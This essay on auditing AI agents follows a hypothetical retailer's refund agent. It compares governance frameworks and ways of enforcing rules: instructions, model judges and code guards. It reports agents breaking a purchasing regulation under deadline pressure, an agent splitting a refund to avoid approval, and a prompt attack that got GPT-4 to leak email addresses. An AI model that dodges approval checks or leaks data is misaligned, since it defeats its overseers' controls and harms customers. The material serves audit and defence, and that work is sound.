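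The number of errors that counts as a failure also needs thought. If 2% of the roughly 6,000 decisions in a quarter were wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about eight wrong ones, and the retailer would pass only about 4% of the time. If 0.5% were wrong, it would pass about 86% of the time. If the criterion allowed no errors, a retailer with only 0.5% wrong would fail in most quarters, and its managers would soon learn to explain the failures away. Reviewing the 400 cases a second time takes about 27 hours a quarter, at four minutes a case. Somebody still has to decide how much error is tolerable, which may be uncomfortable, and a requirement for "appropriate oversight" would have let everyone avoid that decision.

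*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) explains why the columns require different evidence. It distinguishes evidence that people followed a process from evidence that lets someone later judge whether the process was adequate to the risk. An approval record shows only that the employee clicked. To judge her decision, the auditor needs to know what information she had at the time. A refund she approved in March can look foolish in April because of a tracking update that arrived after she decided. Solozobov adds that records of human intervention cannot by themselves distinguish real judgement from a formality. His argument is analytical, but it supports having a second employee decide the same cases from scratch.

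A retailer with many agents can start the same exercise by listing what each agent can do. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a register that links each capability to a risk and an example of how harm could occur. Each risk then becomes a rule that software enforces or a decision that a person must take. In the paper's healthcare example, an agent with access to patient records might leak identifying details in a summary, so it gets read-only access, with keys that cover only de-identified data. The register is a proposal, but it can help a retailer find gaps early. If nobody can name a possible harm or a rule for a capability, that capability probably needs more thought.

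### Measuring vagueness

The retailer can test whether its new wording is clearer. Diver suggested giving a random sample of a rule's audience a set of hypothetical cases to decide. Agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, agreement with the rule-maker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He considered such measures expensive and approximate, but they would be fairly cheap for the retailer because it has thousands of real cases on file.

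In an invented trial, two auditors independently judge the same 50 refund decisions. Under "appropriate oversight", each auditor fails 25 decisions, and they agree on 30 of the 50, or 60%. That is less impressive than it sounds, since two people who decided by tossing coins would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

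Here kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The auditors then judge the same decisions under the converted criteria. One auditor fails 25 decisions and the other fails 24, and they agree on 47 of the 50, or 94%. Chance agreement is still 50%, so kappa rises to 0.88. Both kappa values are rough because there are only 50 cases, but their approximate 95% ranges (−0.07 to 0.47, and 0.75 to 1) do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

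Such a trial can mislead if nearly every case is an easy pass. Suppose each auditor fails two of the 50 decisions, but not the same two. They agree on 46 decisions (92%) but on none of the failures, and kappa is slightly below zero. The retailer should include plenty of borderline cases and look at the failures separately. It should also use auditors who have not worked together. Black's point about shared understanding implies that two colleagues may agree on what "appropriate" means out of habit, while an outsider reading the same words would not know what was meant.

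High agreement between auditors doesn't show that a criterion is good. Diver's example of a perfectly transparent rule is a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel. Auditors would agree perfectly when applying it (a kappa of 1), but it would not improve safety. So the retailer also has to compare the auditors' answers with the answers it wanted.

AI developers face a similar problem, because they write long specifications of how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve leading models scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and this divergence strongly predicted problems in the specifications, such as contradictions and ambiguous principles. Some of the divergence presumably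 arose because developers want different behaviour. The more telling result for an auditor is that three models agreed only moderately when they judged responses against the same published specification.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He, Nimra Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods from law to revise ambiguous principles and to constrain how interpreters read them. On 5,000 scenarios, both methods made a panel of interpreters more consistent in their judgements. The retailer could similarly ask several language models to apply a draft criterion to old cases. If the models disagree, the wording probably needs work. The retailer should still test the criterion on people even if the models agree, since models may share habits of interpretation that its auditors do not.

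Some words in a requirement have conflicting definitions. Khan and colleagues point out that two AI systems may both be described as "fair" while one applies demographic parity and the other equalized odds. For refunds, demographic parity would mean approving the same share of claims from each group of customers. Equalized odds would mean approving valid claims at the same rate in every group, and likewise for invalid claims. Suppose 80 of 100 claims from one region are valid and 60 of 100 from another, and the agent pays exactly the valid ones. It satisfies equalized odds but breaches demographic parity by 20 percentage points. An auditor cannot determine which definition applies by gathering more evidence, so the criterion has to state which one the retailer chose.

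### When people meet the letter and defeat the purpose

Two auditors could fully agree about the main rule and still pass an agent that paid a $300 refund as two refunds of $150. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, studied this kind of conduct, which is called creative compliance. It satisfies the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Black illustrates it with a rule that requires firms to carry out any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A firm that wants more time can combine small orders into one of 10,000 or more. Numerical targets can also be gamed, and Black cites studies of how British hospitals gamed the targets that central government set.

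When the refund agent splits a refund into smaller payments, it may be unclear whose idea it was. A customer might have asked for two payments, an employee might have suggested it to avoid a queue, or the agent might have tried smaller amounts after the payment system rejected $300. The auditor can rarely prove a motive, so it helps to write rules that apply to split refunds whatever the reason for them.

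The simplest remedy is a purpose clause, such as "nobody may divide, delay or relabel a refund in order to avoid approval". Like the principles the FSA used against Citigroup, it covers dodges nobody has thought of yet. But the words "in order to" make a breach depend on motive, and the payment system cannot enforce the clause. Auditors may also disagree about it as much as they did about appropriate oversight. The FSA had to show that a firm was at fault before it could punish a breach of a principle, and the retailer could adopt a similar limit. If the auditor found a dodge that no specific rule forbids, the retailer would add a rule against it and treat the earlier payments as deviations only if someone had knowingly avoided approval.

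A rule based on totals avoids the question of motive. The retailer could require approval once the refunds, credits and vouchers for one order exceed $200 in total. The payment system would then stop a second payment of $150, because it would bring the total to $300. But payments could still be split across two orders by the same customer. Adding up everything a customer receives within 30 days would catch that too, but it would also catch honest customers who had several small problems. If this brought in 3% of the 38,000 smaller refunds, the approving employee would get 1,140 more requests a month. Reviewing all 3,140 carefully would take 209 hours, more than one full-time job, so she would probably start approving requests without reading them. A reasonable compromise is to require approval based on the total for each order and have the auditor examine each customer's total afterwards.

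The auditor can also look for payments bunched just below the threshold. If the agent pays 100 refunds a month between $180 and $190 but 400 between $190 and $200, the threshold is probably influencing the refunds. The bunching may be innocent, since shops often price goods at $199, so the auditor should compare each refund with what the customer originally paid.

Every fixed rule will sometimes give a bad result, so the retailer needs a way to make exceptions. Without one, employees will invent their own, perhaps by sharing a login when the approver is ill. For each exception, the retailer should record who allowed it, which refund it covers, why it was allowed, and when it expires. Diver warned that handling requests for exceptions can take up much of the effort that a clear rule was meant to save. The records help to limit this work. If 45 of the quarter's 60 exceptions concern parcels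 that the courier has already confirmed as lost, the retailer can write that case into the rule and stop granting exceptions for it. The auditor can also use the records to investigate a sudden rise in exceptions for one employee or one kind of product.

Rules that are never breached deserve as much attention as rules that are breached often. If the main rule shows no deviations for a year in which the payment system rejected 40 unapproved refunds, the control was working. If the system rejected none, the agent may never have attempted one, or the check may be switched off. Attempting an unapproved refund in the test copy will show which. With a rule that requires judgement, there may be no breaches because no decision could breach it. For example, 5,000 decisions may have passed a policy that employees must "give due consideration to the customer's circumstances" for this reason. The auditor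 can ask the retailer to describe a realistic case that would breach the policy. If nobody at the retailer can, the retailer should rewrite the policy or delete it.

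## What existing frameworks for agents require

The retailer could start from a published framework rather than write all its requirements from scratch, and an insurer or a large customer may insist on a particular one. The candidates differ in purpose. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, is voluntary government guidance, while the EU AI Act is a law. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) comes from NIST, the US government's standards agency. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major security risks in agents.

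| Framework | Does it address agents? | Can a named clause be failed? | What evidence does it demand? | Who checks? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework (version 1.5) | Yes, throughout | Some clauses could be, if an organisation adopted them | None, though it recommends logs and tests | The organisation itself | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Not by name | Yes, mainly for "high-risk" systems | Technical documentation and logs | The provider itself in most cases, then national authorities | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |
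| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not by name | Yes, mostly on whether a process exists and people follow it | Policies, impact assessments, internal audits | A certification body | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
| NIST AI RMF | Not by name; supplements on agents are planned | No, it sets no pass mark | None | The organisation itself | Nothing |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, throughout | Yes | Test results and proof of controls | An outside auditor | No certificate |
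| OWASP's list | Yes, throughout | No, it lists risks | None | Whoever uses it | Nothing |

Only the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 have all three of the following: requirements that an organisation can fail, an outside party that checks them, and a consequence for failing. Of these frameworks, only AIUC-1 is about agents.

### The gap in coverage

The most systematic comparison is in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), by Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar of the audit firm Eticas. They sorted AI risks into categories such as privacy, bias and security, looked for the nearest counterpart to each risk in 18 frameworks, and graded the match as close, weak or absent. One category covers agents, including tool misuse, unintended actions and failures among agents that work together.

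Galdon Clavell and colleagues found a close match for bias and fairness in 12 of the 18 frameworks, but a close match for agents in only five. Those five are AIUC-1, OWASP's list, a profile that adapts the AI RMF to agents, and two catalogues of risks. The EU AI Act and the AI RMF itself had weak matches for agents, and the other 11 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, had none. The researchers attribute the gap to timing, since laws and international standards take years to negotiate and agents came into use in roughly 18 months. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 alone will be partial, and that the auditor needs to add a framework written for agents.

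The firm's own auditors made the matches in the mapping by hand and regard them as tentative. The firm also sells audits, so it benefits if customers believe that existing frameworks fall short. According to the paper's text, only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly, but its table also shows a close match to AIR 2024, an academic catalogue of risks. The paper omits Singapore's framework, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes as apparently the only formal framework for agents. That description is accurate only if one excludes private standards such as AIUC-1.

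A framework can apply to agents even if it doesn't mention them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whatever AI systems an organisation includes in its scope, whether or not they are agents. A certifier could ask whether the retailer had assessed the possible effects of the refund agent, and the retailer would fail if it hadn't. But the standard contains nothing about an agent that responds to a blocked $450 payment by making three payments of $150, so the retailer's own risk assessment would have to identify that problem.

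### Three clauses put to the test

The wording of individual clauses matters as much as coverage. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA advises organisations to "ensure all agent actions are logged and attributable". An auditor could test this at the retailer by checking the agent's log for each of the 40,000 refunds on the bank's list for March. If 60 were missing, the retailer would clearly have failed. But "actions" may or may not include attempts that a control blocked, such as the one missing from the log in Nian and colleagues' example. "Attributable" could mean traceable to the agent, to the employee who gave it the task or to the person who owns the agent. The clause is worth borrowing, with one more sentence to settle both points, although the retailer would face no penalty for ignoring it.

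AIUC-1 has a control called "Prevent PII leakage", where PII means personally identifiable information, such as a customer's email address. Read literally, this control is even easier to fail, since one leaked address is enough. But whether an auditor finds a leak depends on how hard they try to cause one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the text the model was working with, then tried to get it to reveal them. The model revealed none when they simply asked, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after they showed it one example of a model disclosing such an address, and in 84% after three examples.

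This model passed the easiest test and failed the other two, so auditors who claimed to apply the same control could have reached opposite verdicts depending on which test they ran. Averaging the three results, which gives 45%, would obscure that the protection worked only against people who made no effort to defeat it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system by its worst result and record separately whether the failures are isolated or widespread. Their thresholds are a first attempt and the model is old, but for newer systems too, a clause that forbids something absolutely should come with a description of the test, including which attacks the auditor must try and how often.

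Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. A company that never answers such requests fails to comply. If it sends everyone the same two-line letter, compliance depends on what the auditor considers meaningful, so this part of the clause is a judgement rule. The requirement to explain the decision's main elements is easier to test, because an auditor can compare the letter with the case file. For example, a letter that mentions only "overall fit" omits a main element if the file shows that the company rejected the application because of a gap in employment.

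### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Refunds are not a listed use, so these duties probably would not apply to the refund agent, even though it pays out more than $2 million a month. They would apply to an agent that filters applications for a weekend job in the same company's shops.

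The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and offers or uses it under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A retailer that built its own recruitment agent would be both. The provider must design the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An auditor can easily check whether logs exist and how old they are. For most systems, however, the Act describes the logs' contents only by purpose, such as helping to identify risks. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

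The rules on human oversight follow the same pattern. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it. The deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An auditor can ask for their names and training records and test the stop button, but it is much harder to establish whether the oversight is effective. For remote biometric identification, however, nobody may generally act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement is about as testable as the retailer's main rule. Lawmakers could be this precise because the requirement covers a single use, whereas the general articles have to cover everything from exam marking to border control.

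None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before putting it on the market, so an outsider may examine it closely only after something has gone wrong.

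Even then, some requirements will need more detail. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining how to assess it. European standards bodies are writing technical specifications, but a retailer that wants to prepare its recruitment agent now must choose its own measure of accuracy and record the reason for its choice.

### Management standards and NIST's unfinished work

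ISO/IEC 42001 is a clear case of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. It requires the organisation to set policies and objectives and to run internal audits. An annex lists controls for impact assessment, data, the assignment of responsibilities and other matters, and the organisation may leave some out if it can justify doing so. One control requires event logs at least while a system is in use, but the organisation decides what to record.

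The certifier therefore looks mainly for evidence that these processes exist and operate. If the retailer never assessed the refund agent's impact, the certifier can record a nonconformity, require a correction and, in a serious case, withhold or withdraw the certificate. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the standard applies to management processes and does not measure how the AI system behaves. A retailer could hold the certificate while its agent overpaid 3% of customers, if it had assessed that risk, set an objective and was following its plan.

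Still, Galdon Clavell and colleagues give a reason to take management standards seriously. In their experience, poor governance is the main cause of real incidents. They say systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check them for fairness before use. They give no figures, but if they are right, a standard that forces an organisation to assign the check to someone could prevent more harm than a sophisticated test that nobody has to run.

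ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including rules on auditor competence. It is meant to prevent the kind of lack of expertise that GAO found among US meat inspectors. This should make a certificate a more trustworthy statement about the organisation's management. The standard doesn't change what the certificate covers, so an insurer still has to read the scope to find out whether the refund agent is included.

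The AI RMF, which NIST published in 2023, also concerns the organisation of work. It groups activities under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Some of the activities are concrete, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems. But the framework is voluntary, NIST sets no pass mark and nobody issues an official certificate. If a supplier describes its platform as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", the retailer should ask which activities the supplier carried out and what it found.

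NIST is also working on more testable requirements for agents through overlays to SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies have to use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how long it keeps its audit records. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance and set values for these blanks. An overlay for agents might, for instance, require a log entry for every tool call and a retention period of one year, which an auditor could test directly.

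NIST has not yet published an SP 800-53 control overlay for AI agents. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposals when it was updated on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text on the page was an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from historical data. The October update concerned the project's name, which was Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

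The overlays will also be limited to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An overlay for agents could help the retailer control who can edit its approval database, but is unlikely to cover whether a customer deserved a refund. The retailer could already fill in the blanks in SP 800-53 for its own agents, and would only need to compare its choices with NIST's once an overlay appears.

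### The argument that existing rules already apply

The absence of rules written for agents matters less if general law already covers what agents do. Four UK regulators took this position in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. They were the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Ofcom and the data protection regulator (ICO), which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises the regulators' message as follows: consumer protection law applies to AI products, and businesses remain responsible for what their agents do.

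On 16 November the regulators followed this with a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect firms to identify and meet the applicable requirements before launch and to assess later product changes against them. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA still holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance when a third party supplied the AI system.

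Laws that don't mention AI can still set precise requirements that apply when a company uses an agent. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, requires a shop to refund a customer for faulty goods within 14 days of agreeing that the refund is due. Suppose the retailer also sells in the UK, and its agent accepts a customer's claim for a large refund on 3 March. If the request then waits in the approving employee's queue until 20 March, the retailer has broken the law. An auditor can check this by comparing the date the claim was accepted with the date the refund was paid. None of the six frameworks in the table contains this deadline, so the retailer also has to look for requirements in consumer and data protection law.

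Other duties are much harder to apply. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and firms may disagree about which harms from an agent are foreseeable. The ICO accepts that agents raise novel questions. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), an ICO director writes that organisations must be able to demonstrate their compliance on an ongoing basis, but the ICO's guidance on agents isn't due until spring 2027. Until then, firms have to demonstrate compliance while the ICO is still working out how the rules apply to agents.

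In November, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. Legal 500 reports that Meta amended its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. Existing powers were enough to change a large company's contract within weeks. It is too early to know whether the agent's behaviour also changed, and the CMA said it would continue to review how Muse works in practice.

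A smaller retailer will usually have to obtain this kind of influence through its contracts. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that is happy for a supplier's agent to check order status but wants to assess separately any feature that lets it request a refund. If the supplier has a general right to update its service, it may be able to add that feature without asking. The contract should therefore define what the agent may initially do and how the parties approve changes. A related problem is that a customer's personal agent may submit the refund claim. The FCA has told financial firms to work out how they would recognise such an agent, what consents are in place and what it is allowed to do, and the retailer would be wise to do the same.

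### Whether guidance that nobody can fail is worth having

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that it can keep up with the technology. Singapore released the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In the update, IMDA added coverage of the risks of systems with several agents, advice on managing changes, and ways to monitor whether human approvers are still paying attention. By contrast, the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems will begin more than three years after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

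General guidance also spreads more easily because it is easier to accept. In the UK regulators' consultation, organisations wanted rules that focus on outcomes and build on existing law. According to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, they preferred to avoid new primary legislation specific to agents. But they also wanted greater clarity about how the rules apply. These wishes are hard to satisfy together, because a regulator can usually provide clarity only by committing to more specific rules.

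One objection to such guidance is that anyone can claim to follow it. A retailer could say that it "makes humans meaningfully accountable", one of the four parts of Singapore's framework, while leaving the employee who approves requests with 95 a day, and no certifier would contradict it. This vagueness may be part of the guidance's appeal, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Feedback from 60 companies shows that people read the guidance, and the case studies show that some applied it, but companies supplied those accounts themselves. No one has yet compared faults at organisations that follow the framework with faults at others.

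Certifiable standards also give an organisation that wants the certificate a reason to do little more than what the certifier checks, and adding a newly discovered risk to a standard may take years. OWASP's list has no pass mark, but it gives testers specific things to try, such as feeding false information into an agent's memory or getting the agent to misuse a tool. An audit that includes those tests could find faults that a certifier checking for good management would miss.

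On balance, the charge is right about using voluntary guidance as an audit criterion but too harsh about its value as a source of criteria. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval in the system itself where possible, because an agent may "forget" or bypass an instruction. This advice binds nobody, but once the retailer adopts it as a rule, an auditor can fail the retailer for relying on the agent's instructions. If an insurer makes the rule a condition of cover, a failure also costs money. A regulator can have the same effect without new legislation. In March 2026 the DRCF published a discussion paper on the subject. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that it stressed auditable records and human involvement that goes beyond rubber-stamping. The discussion paper expressly did not state the regulators' policy, but the Mondaq article, written by a law firm,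 advised businesses to take it seriously.

### Choosing a base

For the refund agent, Singapore's framework is the best starting point of the six. It deals with the decisions the retailer faces and mentions approval for payments above a set amount. The retailer should add OWASP's list when it designs security tests. If the insurer wants an independent verdict on the agent itself, AIUC-1 is the closest fit, provided the insurer also checks how rigorously the auditor tested the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense for a company with dozens of agents and no settled way to manage them. If the retailer recruits in the EU, the recruitment agent needs the EU AI Act as its base, whatever other frameworks the retailer adopts.

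Before committing to a framework, the retailer can look for the clause that a known fault would breach. Suppose three employees approve large refunds through one shared login. The EU AI Act's oversight duties would probably not apply to refunds. A certifier could object under ISO/IEC 42001 if the retailer's own policy forbade shared logins, but perhaps not otherwise. IMDA's clause about attributable actions comes close, but it refers to the agent's actions, and the employees made these approvals. The shared login clearly breaches only the retailer's main rule, which requires approval by a named employee.

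A framework will therefore supply headings, risks and some useful clauses, but the retailer still has to write the criteria. The retailer can save work later by noting beside each criterion which outside clauses it helps to satisfy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that seven frameworks address the leakage of personal data, so the results of one well-designed test could be used as evidence for all seven. The note should include each framework's version, because Singapore's changed within four months, and the retailer will need to know which criteria to review when a new version appears.

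## Making the agent keep to the rules

The retailer's main rule is now precise enough to audit, but the agent still has to follow it. The retailer can write the rule into the agent's instructions, have a second language model judge each action before the agent takes it, or build the rule into software between the agent and the payment system. The choice determines which rules the retailer can express, how they fail and what an auditor can find afterwards.

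| | Written instructions | Model judge | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Anything people can put into words | Anything people can put into words, applied to each action | Conditions on recorded fields, such as amounts and names |
| How it fails | The agent misreads the rule or gives other demands more weight | The judge gets an unclear case wrong, in either direction | It misses whatever the conditions leave out, and stops legitimate cases that happen to match |
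| What evidence it leaves | The text of the rule and the agent's conversation | A verdict and a stated reason for each action | The fields, the decision and the version of the rule for each action |

### How reliably agents follow instructions

The easiest place to put a rule is in the agent's instructions, but other text also influences what the model does next. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) measured how much that other text matters. Twelve language models each played a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat. The instructions told the assistant to watch costs and mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. An employee then asked it to pick one of five suppliers of toner cartridges. Two suppliers held an environmental certificate, and the cheaper of them charged $5,200. The cheapest supplier without one charged $2,800 and delivered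 five days sooner. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, the fine for breaking it and the pressure on the assistant, and ran each combination 25 times.

When the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier, without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of runs. When the instructions said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100% across models.

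Adding a fine to the strict wording could make compliance worse. When the instructions mentioned a $2,400 fine and described detection as unlikely, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, although five models stayed at 100%. The researchers suggest that the fine turned a prohibition into a price. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480, while breaking the rule saves $2,400. When the fine was $7,200 and likely to be imposed, Gemini again complied every time.

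In the study's main result, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models, but a third of the combinations behind these figures used wording that told the assistant the rule was not mandatory. An assistant that chose a cheap supplier in those runs broke no rule. The neutral wording is also a weak test of obedience, since it doesn't command anything. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses this problem, where an ambiguous policy makes the agent appear to be at fault.

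The results under pressure are harder to dismiss. With the neutral wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but the other eleven models reached only 0% to 45%. A manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. News that another company had been fined, by contrast, raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

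Customers who want refunds are often in a hurry, so the refund agent will face this kind of pressure every day. But the experiment tested only one purchasing decision, and the assistant could recommend a supplier but not place an order. With 25 runs, the figure for any one combination is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The twelve models did not include Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship models, which may do better. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models complied, so a retailer would have to test its own model.

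Benchmarks of customer-service agents come closer to the refund agent's work. A widely used one is τ²-bench, which grew out of τ-bench (2024). According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing data. Some tasks require it to refuse a request that the policy forbids, and others to carry out a permitted one correctly. It passes only if the database ends in the right state and its conversation meets the stated conditions. This scoring penalises both refusing every request and granting every request. But an agent could skip a required check and still reach the right final state, so the retailer should also examine the order of the steps.

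How developers organise the agent's work can matter as much as the model. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tested agents in 703 customer-support conversations with multi-step policies. In a more structured set-up, GPT-4o-mini followed policy better than the larger GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the finding is a reason for the retailer to guide the agent through a refund one step at a time instead of giving it one long policy.

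An agent's own explanations can help an auditor find violations. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that the assistant mentioned the regulation in 96% of them, usually while arguing for an exception. In the other 4%, it recommended the supplier on price, quality or delivery alone. Searching the conversations for the regulation would therefore find most violations, but not all. A more compliant model's violations are not necessarily easier to find this way. Mistral Small, the second most compliant model overall, had the highest share of violations that didn't mention the regulation, at 7.4%.

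### A second model as judge

A model judge reads each proposed action and decides whether it complies with the policy. Because it reads language, it can apply rules that depend on what somebody said. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, argue that many company policies contain such rules. A policy may require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation or look something up first, and checking the amount alone would not show whether the agent had done either. Their judge sees the same conversation as the agent, and when it rejects an action, it tells the agent how to correct it. In their tests on τ²-bench, it caught more violations than guards that looked only at the values in the tool call, while blocking fewer actions.

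The judge is also a language model, so like the agent, it can misread a case or be persuaded to make an exception. Kang and colleagues report that their judge refused just as accurately in three kinds of adversarial test, which is encouraging, but they were testing their own judge. A judge also slows the agent down, because each judged action adds another wait for a language model to answer, typically between one and 30 seconds for interactive agents.

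*Parallax* (2026) shows that a stricter judge can block more attacks but also more legitimate actions. The system combines several layers of checks, and its test assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so it sends harmful actions straight to the checks. In the default setting, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks that got through were ambiguous actions that the model judge had classified as harmless. In the strictest setting, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. A retailer could not run a refund service at that rate, so it would have to accept some misses or send the doubtful cases to a person.

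### Rules enforced in code

Ordinary software can enforce a rule if it sits between the agent and its tools. Developers usually have to add it themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, has no built-in point at which software checks a policy before a call runs, according to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*. An enforced rule works in five steps:

1. The software intercepts the tool call, which is the agent's request to use a tool, and the agent waits.
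2. It reads the fields of the call, such as the order number and the amount, and looks up any other facts the rule needs.
3. It evaluates the rule.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person's approval.
5. It writes a record of the call and the decision.

For the refund agent, the main rule could look like this, using the total for each order so that split refunds count together:

```
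when the agent calls pay_refund(order, amount):
    decision = BLOCK              # unless a line below changes it
    given = refunds + credits + vouchers so far on this order

    if amount > 0 and given + amount <= 200:
        decision = ALLOW
    else if amount > 0:
        approval = unused approval for this order and this exact amount
        if approval exists and the approver is a named employee:
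            decision = ALLOW
        else if the approval system is working:
            decision = HOLD       # goes to the employee's queue

    write record(time, order, amount, given, approval, decision, rule version)
    if decision is ALLOW and the record was written:
        mark any approval as used, then pay
```

The code checks for an approval at the moment of payment, so it can only find one that already exists and doesn't need to compare times. It also doesn't use anything the customer wrote, so a deadline that would influence the models in Okamoto and colleagues' study has no effect on it.

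Nian and colleagues point out that enforcement also produces good evidence. The record includes payments that the software held or blocked as well as those it made, so the auditor can see whether the agent tried something else first. Khan and colleagues recommend storing and logging each version of a rule, so an auditor can tell which limit was in force when the agent made a payment.

Programmers can use AgentSpec, a small language designed by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), instead of writing every rule from scratch. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In their payment example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the agent to reconsider. Someone who cannot program could probably read such a rule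 and object to it, which helps when the finance department has to confirm that the code matches its policy. Nian and colleagues note that AgentSpec does not store a lasting audit record, so the retailer would have to add one.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that controls a household robot. The test included ten categories of hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, caught 71% of the hazards. A retailer can let a model draft its rules, but someone has to look for the cases the draft leaves out.

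Rules in code can also stop harmless actions, because they check an action's form rather than its consequences. In a test with a programming agent, one rule flagged 24 programs for using a potentially dangerous technique. The researchers inspected all 24, found them harmless and let them run. A person who has to clear that many false alarms may soon start approving actions without properly checking them.

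### What 48 blocked attacks can show

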